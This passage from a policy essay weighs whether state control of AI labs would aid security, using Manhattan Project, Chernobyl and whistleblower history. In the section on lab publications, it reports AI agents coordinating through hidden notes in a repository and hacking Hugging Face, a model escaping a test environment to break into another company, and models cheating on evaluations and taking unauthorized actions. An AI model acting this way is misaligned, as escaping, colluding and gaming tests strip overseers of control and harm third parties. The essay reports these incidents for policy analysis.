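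Hart and colleagues' model predicts this corner-cutting because the public bears most of the harm from a theft. But the evidence comes largely from anonymous interviews. The publicly documented cases that Harris and Harris cite include trade secrets that a Google engineer passed to Chinese firms, phishing emails to OpenAI staff and a stolen Microsoft key. These cases leave little doubt that China is interested in the labs, but they don't establish that it has a frontier model's weights.

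Harris and Harris want the country to prepare for a state project, but they don't expect one to be secure from the start. Data centers use many Chinese components, so a national project built from today's parts could contain hidden access points. Finding other suppliers would take years.

The labs have improved since then, though it is hard to say by how much. When Anthropic introduced stronger protections with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it aimed to stop criminal groups and corporate spies, but did not claim to stop sophisticated insiders or a state that specifically targeted the company. That puts the protections at roughly the third level. *Security*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI, noted that labs do not publicly state which level they have reached, and that researchers sometimes still kept weights on their laptops.

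Security Level 5, the top level, had no detailed requirements for AI data centers until May 2026, when the first revision of the *SL5 Standard for AI Security* appeared. In 2025, Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* had proposed a national effort to reach that level. A government could fund such an effort without taking over any labs.

### How well states keep secrets

The security case for a takeover depends on governments being better at keeping secrets. The Manhattan Project is the obvious model, but the army failed to catch its most important spies during the war. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist in the British team at Los Alamos, gave a Soviet courier a detailed description of the plutonium bomb in June 1945. Theodore Hall, a 19-year-old physicist, had separately passed on information about the same design. The Soviet Union tested a close copy of the American bomb in August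 1949, probably a year or two earlier than it could have without spying.

British security officers had cleared Fuchs despite a report that he was a communist, and the Americans relied on their word. Fuchs also benefited because scientists at Los Alamos could discuss almost everything with each other. Oppenheimer had insisted on this because he thought it was necessary to build the bomb, and he was probably right. A state AI project would face the same choice between letting its researchers talk freely and limiting what any one of them could give away.

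Locks at Los Alamos were no better than vetting. The physicist Richard Feynman, in *Los Alamos From Below*, described wooden filing cabinets full of bomb secrets, secured with ordinary padlocks. Anyone could tip a cabinet backward and pull papers out from underneath. After the war he opened a colleague's safe by guessing that the combination was the digits of the mathematical constant *e*. Eight more cabinets had the same combination, and together they held a copy of every document in the laboratory's library. Feynman was a storyteller and told this decades later, but the kind of failure he described is familiar.

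The government has also failed to protect sensitive information more recently. In 2015 the Office of Personnel Management, which keeps the US government's staff files, disclosed that hackers had taken background-investigation records on 21.5 million people. Officials attributed the theft to China. The records listed debts, relatives and foreign contacts, which are useful for recruiting spies. They presumably cover many of the people who would get clearances for a state AI project.

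In August 2016 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began publishing hacking tools belonging to the National Security Agency (NSA). The following May, criminals or state hackers used one of them in WannaCry, a worldwide attack that disrupted British hospitals. Nobody has publicly established how the tools got out. A stolen AI model that is good at hacking would be a similar but more flexible tool. The NSA also runs the classified tests of hacking ability under Trump's June order.

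Failures of secrecy are better known than successes, because a secret that a state keeps well doesn't make the news. During the Second World War, thousands of people at Bletchley Park in Britain read German military codes. Germany never found out, and the public learned of it only in the 1970s. However, one of the staff was passing decoded messages to the Soviet Union.

State projects have guards, vetting and counterintelligence officers that labs mostly lack, so a takeover would probably stop more thieves. History gives much less reason to think it would stop a determined rival state.

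### Workers who didn't know what they were handling

At Oak Ridge, the Manhattan Project separated out the rare form of uranium used in atomic bombs. The army kept the workers from knowing what it was for. Feynman recalled that the staff kept measuring the uranium incorrectly until the physicist Emilio Segrè insisted on visiting. The army objected to the visit because its policy was to keep Los Alamos's information in one place.

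Segrè saw workers wheeling around a large container of uranium solution and asked whether they would handle the purified material the same way. They said they would, and were astonished when he asked whether it would explode.

The army had considered the danger but miscalculated it. It knew how much purified uranium a bomb needed and that the plant would never hold that much. It did not know that water slows neutrons, which makes them far better at causing a chain reaction. In water, a hundredth as much uranium could start one and kill people nearby with radiation. The people at Los Alamos who could have corrected the calculation had never seen the plant, and the people at the plant could not have known it was wrong.

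Feynman then went to Oak Ridge and found more hazards, including large stacks of boxes on opposite sides of the same wall. An officer told him that the colonel wanted him to give the staff safety rules without explaining the physics. Feynman answered that it was "impossible for them to obey a bunch of rules unless they understand" how the material worked. The colonel gave in, and the engineers redesigned the plant. The redesign happened only because Segrè had insisted on a visit that the rules discouraged, and because Oppenheimer had told Feynman to refuse responsibility for the plant's safety unless the right people heard the explanation.

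### A limit that nobody explained

On November 30, 1975, operators were restarting a reactor at the Leningrad nuclear plant when power surged in one part of its core and some of the fuel melted. The reactor was an RBMK, the same type as those at Chernobyl. In an RBMK, the nuclear reaction can speed up as more of the cooling water turns to steam, and the reactor becomes less stable when operators have pulled out most of the control rods.

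After the Leningrad accident, Soviet officials added limits to the rules, including one that required an RBMK to shut down if fewer than the equivalent of 15 control rods remained in its core. According to the Chernobyl engineer Anatoly Dyatlov, writing in Nuclear Engineering International, staff at his plant and others thought this limit was meant to keep power evenly spread. The IAEA, the United Nations' nuclear agency, came to the same conclusion in INSAG-7, its 1992 revised report on the Chernobyl disaster. The operators knew the limit but did not know that dropping below it made the reactor dangerously sensitive to steam. The operating organizations had exchanged so little information that Chernobyl's staff did not know what had caused the Leningrad accident.

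On April 26, 1986, the operators at Chernobyl ran a test with far fewer than 15 control rods in the core. They probably did not know the exact number, because the computer that calculated it was 50 meters from the control panel and took 10 to 15 minutes to update. When they tried to shut down the reactor, the design of the rods caused the reaction to accelerate briefly in the lower part of the core, and the reactor exploded.

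Secrecy does not explain all of this. Engineers at the Ignalina plant in Lithuania discovered the fault in the control rods in 1983, and the chief design engineer told the other RBMK plants about it. He promised to change the design but did not. Apparently many people in the industry believed that the dangerous conditions would never occur, much as shuttle managers came to believe that foam strikes would not cause a disaster.

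But secrecy also delayed the correction after the Chernobyl accident. Soviet experts described the accident to the IAEA in 1986, and the IAEA's first report heavily blamed the operators, partly for breaking a low-power rule that did not exist. Soviet experts first acknowledged the fault in the control rods in 1987, after Western analysts had publicly suggested a similar fault.

### Accidents and experiments that officials hid

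In April 1979 a military laboratory in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk released anthrax spores into the air, and at least 66 people died. The laboratory was part of a weapons program that violated an international treaty. Officials blamed contaminated meat. The KGB took away hospital records, but two local pathologists hid tissue samples and notes.

The Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson had found the meat story plausible in the 1980s. After the Soviet Union collapsed, he and his colleagues went to the city and interviewed survivors and victims' families. Their 1994 study in *Science* mapped where the victims had been during the day on April 2. Nearly all had been in a narrow strip extending about four kilometers downwind of the laboratory, and livestock had died in villages farther along the same line. Outsiders took 15 years to establish what had happened, and did so only after the Soviet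 government fell.

American officials also hid things, though they worked in a democracy. In 1995 a committee appointed by President Clinton reported on several thousand experiments between 1944 and 1974 in which the government had exposed people to radiation. In some of them, doctors working with the Manhattan Project had injected plutonium into 18 hospital patients, almost none of whom had agreed to it. In a 1947 memorandum, the Atomic Energy Commission ordered staff to withhold documents about human experiments that "might have adverse effect on public opinion or result in legal suits".

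The memorandum is the clearest evidence that classification protects officials as well as countries. The Atomic Energy Commission decided what to classify and would also have been the defendant in the lawsuits. A state AI project would have the same conflict of interest if its managers decided whether an embarrassing test result was a national secret.

### What labs publish now

AI labs keep many secrets of their own, including their weights and most of their training methods. A former lab researcher told Harris and Harris that labs were trying to crack down on staff they suspected of talking to the government. Even so, labs publish a surprising amount about their failures. They usually release a model with a system card, which describes what the model did in tests. They also publish alignment research, and several have reported serious accidents since the summer of 2026.

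One incident began inside OpenAI in early May. Nolan recounts it from a talk that two of the company's security researchers gave at the Black Hat conference in August. During a test of an unreleased model, AI agents that were struggling with security tasks started leaving notes for each other in an internal software repository. The notes grew into a kind of message board where agents shared partial hacking methods and handed over work. Agents eventually broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Any lab that runs many agents at once now knows to look for this, but if the project had been classified, the lesson might not have spread even within it.

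In the same week as the talk, Meta disclosed that its Muse Spark 1.1 model had got onto the internet during a security test and broken into another company's system. An outside contractor, Irregular, had set up the test environment incorrectly. Irregular said the error was of the same type as one Anthropic had reported the week before. Expertise did not prevent the error, since Irregular's chief executive is a co-author of RAND's 2024 report on securing weights. Public reports from the two rivals allowed everyone else to check for the same kind of mistake.

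Outside testers publish findings that the labs might not have. In July, Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) reported that frontier models had cheated during its evaluations, and described its own attempts to defeat the systems that companies use to monitor models internally. It also disclosed the 19 unauthorized actions that models took during its tests.

The table gives a rough judgment of which of these publications a normal classification policy would stop if the state controlled the labs.

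| What people can read now | Value to an attacker | Would classification stop it? |
|---|---|---|
| Results of tests for hacking and biological weapons | Moderate, since they indicate which models are worth stealing | Almost certainly |
| Results of tests for deception and cheating | Low | Probably, if the military used the model |
| Alignment research | Varies, as some papers describe useful training methods | Often |
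| Accident reports | Low once someone has fixed the weakness | Partly, since outside victims would still know |
| Outsiders' tests of released models | Low to moderate | No, as long as the public can use the model |

The last row depends on the state continuing to sell the models. Gray Swan can compare how often five AI models cheat because it can use all five. If a model served only the military and intelligence agencies, there would be no such check.

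The US government has already made some of these choices without owning the labs. In June 2026 it stopped its testing center from publishing assessments of models. National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross was one of the officials who gave the instruction, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. The month before, the Commerce Department had removed details of the center's agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI from its website, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*.

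Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, objected in a letter to Cairncross and another official. Budd (2026) accepted that the government had to protect its systems but asked it to let the center publish as much as possible. He pointed out that the center's published work on DeepSeek had exposed security weaknesses and helped businesses avoid an unsafe product.

The center kept publishing. The publication list of NIST, its parent agency, includes evaluations of three Chinese models since June and guidance on handling accidents during training and testing. It includes no evaluation of an American frontier model from those months, although the center's predecessor published joint tests with the British institute in 2024. The defense for this is that publishing a weakness in an American model could help China. But Americans mostly use American models, so the new pattern leaves them better informed about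 the faults of products they are less likely to use.

### The secret measures of August

On August 5, 2026, *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026) described how the White House and the companies were developing safety measures in secret while lawmakers attacked the administration's approach as "ad-hoc". The day before, officials had gone through the new testing framework with the leading companies.

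Parts of the framework are sensible security measures. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the government would keep models in high-security environments during the 30-day review and log in detail who used them. Other parts are vague. The framework covers models with "state-of-the-art" capabilities that pose national security risks, but does not clearly define either term.

The White House could have protected its tests without hiding the whole framework. Trump's June order classifies the hacking benchmarks and the threshold for deciding which models count. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) noted that the order does not classify the framework itself. An official replied that the administration was not going to "broadcast" everything unclassified. In September the administration reached an agreement with the Protect Democracy Project, a nonprofit that had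 sued for the documents. The administration then declined to hand over the most important ones, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

Secrecy about the test questions is easy to justify, because a lab that knew them could train its model to pass, and a hostile state could learn which attacks worry the NSA most. Semafor's columnist wrote that the government's main gain is early knowledge of what new models can do in cyberattack and defense, which any state would keep private. He also doubted that there was much to hide, because nobody yet knows how to certify a model as safe.

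In The Daily Signal's *SCOOP*, Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute said there might be good reasons to classify the benchmark, but "there is no good reason to hide how the program works." That seems right. Publishing who reviews a model, what happens after a bad result and how a lab can appeal would not teach anyone to hack, and it would let outsiders notice mistakes, such as a review that comes too late to catch a danger during training.

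In October it was still unclear whether the framework allows companies to share models with foreign governments, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions*. The answer affects safety because British testers were among those who found the weakness in Fable 5.

A secret threshold could also repeat the problem at Chernobyl. The government shares the threshold with developers only "as appropriate". A lab that learned the threshold without the reasoning behind it could keep its model just below the threshold and still miss the danger it was meant to prevent.

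### Alignment research under classification

Model weights are stored in files, which a lab can lock away while its researchers continue to publish. Methods are harder to protect. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) notes that the techniques behind better models are spread across code, documents, messages and people's heads, and that a short conversation or a glance at a screen can give some of them away. It lists 44 ways to steal them. To guard against such theft, a government would have to restrict what researchers say to each other and to outsiders, and these restrictions would also apply to alignment researchers.

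Safety research would be difficult to exempt from classification because it often improves capabilities too. In 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published a paper on training systems with human judgments of their behavior. They saw the method as a step toward safer AI, and it later became one of the techniques that made ChatGPT possible. A cautious classification officer would have had good reason to withhold the paper.

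Nuclear weapons law is a harsh precedent. Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, information about nuclear weapon design is secret from the moment someone thinks of it, even if that person does not work for the government. If Congress passed a similar law for AI, a university researcher who found a way to detect deception in models might not be able to publish it.

Secret projects can still learn from their mistakes. Naval Reactors, for example, classifies a great deal but teaches its staff about past accidents. A merged AI project could even improve discussion among its members. An alignment researcher at Anthropic who finds a fault cannot now check OpenAI's training data for the same fault, and rival labs have commercial reasons to keep such information from each other. In a single project, researchers from different labs could work on the problem together, as the physicists did at Los Alamos.

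But rivalry also gives labs a reason to publish. Forethought's researchers pointed out that competing labs release safety research partly to look more responsible than their rivals, and examine each other's products for faults. A single project would not have this reason to publish.

Outsiders matter more when they find faults that testing before launch misses. People discovered the important jailbreaks of Fable 5 after its launch, despite thousands of hours of earlier testing. A classified project would have had the same testing but might never have given those people access to the model.

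## How staff could object, and whether they would stay

When outsiders can no longer test a model, the people who built it are the most likely to notice a fault. They can help only if they can object without wrecking their careers and haven't already left.

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman described two things people can do when an organization they work for or buy from gets worse. They can leave, which he called exit, or stay and complain, which he called voice. Managers can learn from a resignation that something is wrong, but from a complaint they can also learn what it is. They can easily ignore a complaint that has no consequences for them, so Hirschman argued that voice works better when the person complaining can credibly threaten to leave.

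Suppose a lab wants to skip a safety test to save $50 million, and 20 researchers object. Each departure would cost the lab $10 million in delays and hiring. If rival labs would hire any of them immediately and half are prepared to go, the lab expects to lose $100 million, so it does better to run the test. If the government merged the labs into one national project, the researchers could still leave for a university, another industry or another country, but perhaps only two would. The expected loss would fall to $20 million, and the project would skip the test.

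A departure also does less damage to an employer with no competitors. Former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic, now a rival. Jan Leike, who helped lead OpenAI's work on controlling superhuman systems, resigned in May 2024, complaining that safety had taken a back seat to "shiny products". He joined Anthropic within weeks and kept working on the same problem.

Exit can also weaken voice. In Hirschman's example of a declining public school, the parents who care most about quality move their children to private schools first, so the school loses the people who would have complained most effectively. He saw something similar in Nigeria's state railway. Its most demanding customers switched to trucks and the treasury covered its losses, so its managers had little reason to improve. Hirschman thought a tight monopoly might do better in such cases, because the people who care would have to stay and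 push for improvement.

The best argument that consolidation could help dissent is that researchers would have no rival lab to join. A government that took over one lab and left the others private would risk repeating the railway's experience, with the most worried researchers moving to competitors at public expense. If it merged all the labs, those researchers would have to raise their objections inside, which would help only if somebody in charge had a reason to listen.

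### Objecting inside the Manhattan Project

Scientists had the most influence over the Manhattan Project before they joined it. The army planned to run Los Alamos as a military laboratory with the scientists in uniform. Isidor Rabi and Robert Bacher, physicists with good jobs at the wartime radar laboratory at MIT, thought military discipline would ruin scientific debate. Bacher's letter accepting a job at Los Alamos also served as his resignation, effective the day it became a military installation. The army never carried out the plan, and the University of California ran the laboratory under contract.

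By the summer of 1945 the scientists had much less bargaining power. In June a committee at the project's Chicago laboratory, chaired by the physicist James Franck, argued in a report against dropping the bomb on Japan without warning. The committee proposed demonstrating the bomb on a barren island in front of international observers. It predicted that the United States could not keep its discoveries secret for long and that using the bomb would start an arms race.

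Franck took the report to Washington on June 12. Four physicists were advising the government on the bomb's use: Oppenheimer, Enrico Fermi, Ernest Lawrence and Arthur Compton. They rejected a demonstration, writing, "We see no acceptable alternative to direct military use." The government's main advisory committee on the bomb confirmed its position on June 21. Franck's group lost the argument, but it got an answer from fellow scientists within nine days.

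Leo Szilard, the Chicago laboratory's chief physicist, didn't get that far. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Leo Szilard’s Fight to Stop the Bomb* (2016) reports that in the spring he gave a memorandum to James Byrnes, soon to be secretary of state, who refused to pass it to President Truman. In July he wrote a petition asking Truman not to use the bomb until Japan knew the surrender terms and had a chance to accept them.

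Seventy scientists in Chicago signed the final version of the petition. At Oak Ridge it spread quickly until military authorities stopped it, on the grounds that it implied the project had a usable weapon. Edward Teller meant to collect signatures at Los Alamos, but Oppenheimer persuaded him that scientists should not apply that kind of political pressure. Compartmentalization, the rule that workers learn only what their tasks require, also kept the numbers down, because most workers didn't know they were making a bomb.

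General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, insisted that the petition go through official channels. It went from Szilard to Compton, then to Groves's deputy, Kenneth Nichols, and then to Groves. Groves held it until August and then sent it to the office of Henry Stimson, the secretary of war. An assistant there filed it as "Secret", and neither Stimson nor Truman saw it.

Other scientists shared Szilard's doubts. Farrington Daniels, the Chicago laboratory's director, polled 150 of its scientists that July. Fifteen percent wanted the military to use the bomb in whatever way would minimize Allied deaths, while 83 percent chose one of three options that involved a demonstration.

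Groves also looked for evidence against Szilard. On July 4 he wrote to Frederick Lindemann, Winston Churchill's science adviser, asking about a meeting Szilard had requested with Lindemann in 1943. *Groves Seeks Evidence against Szilard, July 4, 1945* reproduces the letter and explains that Groves could have brought charges if Szilard had revealed secrets at the meeting. Lindemann had no evidence to give him. After Japan surrendered, the Manhattan District, the army's name for the project, reminded Szilard by letter that the Espionage Act still applied. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, few of the petition's signers kept working in the weapons industry, because many could not get a clearance and others no longer wanted one.

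Szilard objected to how a government at war planned to use the bomb, a decision that elected leaders had a strong claim to make. He had not found a fault in the bomb, but the people who stopped him used methods that would work equally well against an engineer reporting one.

The same scientists did far better once the war was over, when they could talk about the bomb openly and most of them could go back to a university. In the autumn of 1945 they formed associations, talked to reporters and members of Congress, and lobbied against a bill that would have given the military a large role in atomic energy. The law Congress passed in 1946 put a civilian commission in charge.

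### Leaving in silence

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist in the British team at Los Alamos, wrote in *Rotblat Account* that he had joined to deter Hitler from using a bomb, and that he asked to leave in late 1944 after learning the Germans had given up on theirs. The laboratory's intelligence chief produced a thick file accusing him of planning to parachute into Soviet-held Poland with the bomb's secrets. Rotblat could refute it because the agents had included dated conversations. The chief admitted that the file was worthless but still forbade him to tell anyone why he was leaving. The official reason for his departure was that he was worried about his wife in Poland.

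Rotblat's account, which he published only in 1985, may be too simple. Wellerstein (2012), in *The “Doubts” of General Groves (1946)*, relays an argument by Rotblat's biographer, Andrew Brown, that the British pushed him out. Groves was angry about French scientists who wanted to return to a communist colleague in Paris, and the head of the British team had an interest in removing anyone who wasn't British. Both accounts could be true. But if Rotblat's account of the gag is accurate, his colleagues never had to consider his reasons while the work was going on.

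Rotblat also described why colleagues who shared his doubts stayed. The reason he heard most often was "pure and simple scientific curiosity" about whether the calculations would turn out right. Some thought a quick end to the war would save American lives, and others feared for their careers. He thought most scientists were content to let somebody else decide how to use their work. If a takeover kept the best models and chips in one place, curiosity would probably keep many researchers there too, and they might not be the ones who object.

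### What a clearance can do

Governments tolerate awkward people when they need them. In November 1946, as he handed the project over to the Atomic Energy Commission, Groves told its chairman that he had cleared some scientists despite "considerable doubt as to their character, associations, and absolute loyalty". He had needed their knowledge but now saw no reason to keep them. Wellerstein thinks the group probably included Szilard but apparently not Oppenheimer, although Groves's letter resurfaced in Oppenheimer's case eight years later.

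In October 1949 a committee of scientists chaired by Oppenheimer advised the Atomic Energy Commission against a crash program to build the hydrogen bomb. Truman went ahead anyway. In December 1953 the commission suspended Oppenheimer's clearance, citing his past communist associations and his opposition to the hydrogen bomb, and held a closed hearing the next spring. The three-member board found him loyal but voted two to one against restoring his clearance, with the majority faulting his lack of enthusiasm for the weapon. The commissioners upheld the decision four to one on June 29, 1954, a day before his clearance would have expired.

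The commissioners in the majority said that they had based their decision on Oppenheimer's character and associations, and that he had been free to give his opinion on the hydrogen bomb. Nobody can prove that they were lying. A clearance review lets officials remove a critic for reasons that sound separate from the criticism, and some of those reasons may be true. Oppenheimer, for example, had admitted lying to security officers during the war. The Department of Energy's *Secretary Granholm Statement on DOE Order Vacating 1954 Atomic Energy Commission Decision* (2022) describes "a flawed process that violated the Commission's own regulations". The department vacated the decision 68 years after it was made, long after Oppenheimer's death in 1967.

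### Objecting inside a private lab

Private labs have silenced people as well. In May 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI had required departing employees to sign an agreement never to criticize the company, and threatened to cancel their vested shares if they refused. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on forecasting and governance there, refused even though he believed he was giving up shares worth about 85 percent of his family's wealth. Altman apologized and said he hadn't known about the threat, and the company released former staff from the terms.

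A few weeks later, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, six of them anonymous, published a letter called "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They asked labs to stop enforcing agreements that bar staff from criticizing them over risks, to let staff report concerns anonymously to the board, regulators and an independent body, and not to punish people who went public after those channels failed.

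The most successful staff revolt at a frontier lab had happened six months earlier, and it did nothing for safety. In November 2023, OpenAI's nonprofit board, whose duty was to the company's mission and not its investors, fired Altman. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to quit and follow him to Microsoft, and he was back within five days. Many of those employees were also about to sell shares in a deal that valued the company at $86 billion. The threat of exit worked as Hirschman would have expected, but staff used it to overrule the one body that could dismiss the chief executive. Because employees own part of the lab, they may be a weaker check on it.

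Google's staff had more success with a narrower demand. In 2018 thousands of them signed a letter against Project Maven, a Pentagon program that used AI to analyze drone footage, and several resigned. Google decided not to renew the contract. Amazon and Microsoft then took over the work, according to *Google and OpenAI employees back Anthropic in a legal fight* (Nolan, 2026), so the protest had little effect on what the Pentagon got.

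### The letters of 2026

The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon in early 2026 set off a new round of protests. Staff at Google and OpenAI published an open letter, "We Will Not Be Divided", asking both companies to refuse the military permission to use their models for domestic mass surveillance or for killing people without human oversight. Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic* gives the text. The Decoder counted nearly 50 signers from OpenAI and 175 from Google early on, and the letter eventually had nearly 900 signatures. The Decoder also reported that more than 100 Google AI staff had sent a separate letter to the company's chief scientist, Jeff Dean.

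OpenAI signed its own Pentagon deal within hours after Anthropic's talks collapsed. Caitlin Kalinowski, who led hardware and robotics at OpenAI, resigned, saying the questions of surveillance and lethal autonomy "deserved more deliberation than they got". When Anthropic sued over its "supply chain risk" label, more than 30 employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, including Dean, filed a brief supporting their competitor. They signed in a personal capacity, and Nolan called the brief an unusual show of solidarity.

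In April Google was negotiating to put its Gemini models on the Pentagon's classified networks. AFP's *600 Google staff urge CEO to reject classified military AI contract* (2026) reported that more than 600 employees, including more than 20 directors and vice presidents, had signed a letter to the chief executive, Sundar Pichai. According to The Next Web's *Google’s AI researchers told management to refuse classified military work*, the signers argued that Google could not monitor what happened on a classified network cut off from the internet, so the only safeguard would be the Pentagon's word.

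Google signed anyway. IBTimes UK's *'Incredibly Ashamed'* reported that the agreement bars autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance without human oversight, but gives Google no right to "control or veto lawful government operational decision-making". Andreas Kirsch, a senior DeepMind scientist, wrote that he felt ashamed of his job. In May, DeepMind's British staff began a campaign to form what would be the first union at a frontier lab (Nolan, 2026, *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts*).

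| Protest | What staff wanted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2023 | Altman back as chief executive | He returned within five days |
| Google, 2018 | An end to Project Maven | Google let the contract lapse, and competitors took the work |
| OpenAI and Google, February 2026 | Refusal of surveillance and autonomous killing | OpenAI signed with the Pentagon, and one senior leader resigned |
| Google, April 2026 | No classified military work | Google signed, with limits it cannot enforce |

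The difference between 2018 and 2026 is partly the government's attitude. Google accepted the Pentagon's "any lawful purpose" terms after OpenAI and xAI had (Fortune, 2026). The one lab that had refused them had lost its federal contracts, so a company weighing its staff's unhappiness could see the risk of refusing. Commercial considerations mattered too, since Google had spent the years between rebuilding its defense business and had dropped the promise about weapons from its AI principles.

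Unhappy staff at OpenAI and Google could still apply to Anthropic, a frontier lab that shared their position and was hiring. In a merged project they would have had no such employer. Depending on their clearances, they might also have been unable to file the brief or publish the letters.

Successful protest at a private lab could help bring about a takeover. The Cairo Review predicts that if employees revolted against defense work, officials would look for legal tools to get what they wanted without waiting for the market.

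### One engineer, three employers

Suppose a test result suggests that a new model deceives its testers, and an engineer discovers that her managers deleted the result from the report used to decide whether to release the model. Her legal position depends a great deal on who employs her.

SB 53, in force since January 2026, protects certain employees at private frontier labs in California. Developers cannot punish them for reporting a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the act. These employees can report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, or a manager with the power to fix the problem. The largest developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and tell the person who made the report each month what they have done about it.

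If an employee sues under SB 53 over retaliation and shows that her report contributed to it, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same anyway. But the act covers only employees whose job involves assessing or managing critical safety risks, and it defines "catastrophic" harm as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. A product engineer might not qualify, and a contractor would not. SB 53 also doesn't protect an employee who goes to a newspaper. California's general whistleblower law covers all employees who report lawbreaking, but deleting a bad test result may not be illegal.

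No federal law specifically protects AI whistleblowers. In May 2025 Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican, introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (S. 1792), which would bar retaliation against people who tell the government about AI security lapses or dangers. Grassley's office says that restrictive severance and nondisclosure agreements currently discourage such reports, and that 22 groups support the bill. According to MeriTalk, its original sponsors included three Democrats and three Republicans, and one member of each party planned a House version.

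The AI Whistleblower Protection Act has bipartisan support, but the legislative tracker wtfvote.us showed no action on it after its referral to the Senate's health and labor committee. If the bill does not pass before this Congress ends in early January, somebody will have to reintroduce it.

If the state employed her as an ordinary civil servant, she would in some ways be better off. The Whistleblower Protection Act of 1989 covers most federal employees and protects reports of lawbreaking, gross mismanagement, abuse of authority, or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, with no 50-death threshold. She could even tell a reporter, as long as the information is unclassified and no statute forbids its release. Robert MacLean, an air marshal, was fired for telling a reporter about plans to cut security on overnight flights. Nine years later, in 2015, the Supreme Court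 ruled in his favor, holding that his agency's own secrecy rules didn't count as a statute.

Enforcement depends on officials the president can remove, at least for now. Civil servants take retaliation cases to the Office of Special Counsel and the Merit Systems Protection Board. In early 2025 Trump fired the special counsel and a member of the board. The board then went about half the year without the quorum it needed to decide appeals. Federal employees also have fewer ways to act together than Google's staff, because the law forbids them to strike. In March 2025, citing national security, Trump ended collective bargaining at many agencies, including the Energy and Defense departments.

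If she worked for an intelligence agency, such as the National Security Agency, the Whistleblower Protection Act would not cover her. A 1998 law lets intelligence staff take an "urgent concern" to an inspector general, who can pass it to the agency's head and then to Congress. Later laws forbid reprisals, but executive branch officials enforce those laws.

The best-known test of the system came in 2019, when an intelligence officer complained about Trump's phone call with Ukraine's president. The inspector general found the complaint credible and urgent, but the acting director of national intelligence withheld it from Congress for about a month and released it only after a public dispute. Trump fired the inspector general the following April. Under the same procedure, a complaint about a state AI project could go through the current director, Jay Clayton, who also leads the White House's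 Super Intelligence Force.

A staff member who objected would be most vulnerable through her security clearance. Thomas Egan, a laborer at a submarine base, lost his job after the Navy denied him a clearance over his criminal record and past drinking. In *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), the Supreme Court ruled 5–3 that the Merit Systems Protection Board could not review the reasons for the denial. Egan wasn't a whistleblower, but courts have since relied on the decision to turn away employees who said an agency had revoked their clearance in retaliation. Congress has made such retaliation illegal but hasn't let judges review it.

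| | Private lab in California | Ordinary civil servant | Cleared intelligence worker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has protection | Staff who manage critical safety risks | Most federal employees | Intelligence agency staff |
| Going to the press | SB 53 doesn't protect it | Protected if unclassified and no statute forbids it | Not protected |
| Who judges a claim of retaliation | A court | The Merit Systems Protection Board, then a court | Inspectors general and other officials |
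| Losing a clearance | Matters only if the job needs one | Can end the job, with no review of the reasons by the board | Can end the career, with no review of the reasons by a court |

Most staff of a state AI project would need clearances, whoever formally employed them. A takeover would therefore leave many of them with weaker protection than an Anthropic safety researcher has now, unless Congress wrote stronger protections into the law that created the project. Congress could do that fairly easily, since SB 53's rule on the burden of proof is only a few lines long.

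### What the government can pay

The Wall Street Journal reported at the end of 2025 that OpenAI's stock awards averaged about $1.5 million per employee that year. Meta made some of the most sought-after researchers offers worth over $100 million in 2025. The ordinary federal salary scale stops at $197,200 in 2026. Agencies can exceed it for a few critical posts, but usually only up to about a cabinet secretary's $253,100. The administration's Tech Force, a program announced in December 2025 to bring about 1,000 technologists into government for two years, advertised salaries of roughly $150,000 to $200,000.

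Schneier and Sanders want a nationalized lab to pay civil-service rates, and say employees who don't like it "can go elsewhere". They offer staff a chance to return to the mission that drew many of them to the labs, which would appeal to some. But their plan involves only OpenAI and Anthropic, so Google, xAI and Meta could hire everyone who left, and the public would own two labs with fewer of the people who made them valuable.

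Pay is a political obstacle more than a financial one. Paying 4,000 people an average of $1.5 million a year would cost $6 billion annually, less than 1 percent of the defense budget. But Congress would have to defend salaries many times higher than the president's $400,000, which it has rarely been willing to do.

### Nationality and clearances

The think tank MacroPolo studied researchers who had papers at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, in 2022. Among the top researchers working at American institutions, 38 percent had taken their first degree in China, 37 percent in the United States and about a quarter elsewhere. A first degree is an imperfect guide to nationality, and many of those who studied abroad have since become American citizens, but a project limited to Americans would still lose a large share of the field.

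Security clearances normally require US citizenship, with narrow exceptions for foreigners who have rare skills. An investigation for a top-secret clearance took about eight months on average in 2025, and longer for people with relatives abroad. A leading lab can release several new models in that time. The government has already imposed one sudden nationality rule. Its June 2026 order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shut out Anthropic's foreign employees, some of whom had helped to build the models, according to SiliconANGLE.

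The Manhattan Project relied on immigrants and foreigners, including Fermi, Szilard, Teller, Rotblat and Bethe, and Groves cleared people he had doubts about because he needed them quickly. One of the foreigners, Klaus Fuchs, was a spy, but others were among the project's most important scientists. A state AI project would have to accept some of the same risk or do without a large part of the world's talent.

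### Contractors as a way round the rules

The United States already has a way to hire scientists for government work at closer to market pay. The Energy Department owns 17 national laboratories, and contractors run 16 of them. The contractor, which is a university, a company or a partnership of both, employs the staff, while the department funds the laboratory and sets its mission. The scientists are not civil servants, so the federal salary scale does not apply to them, and the contractor can hire and promote them without following civil service procedures.

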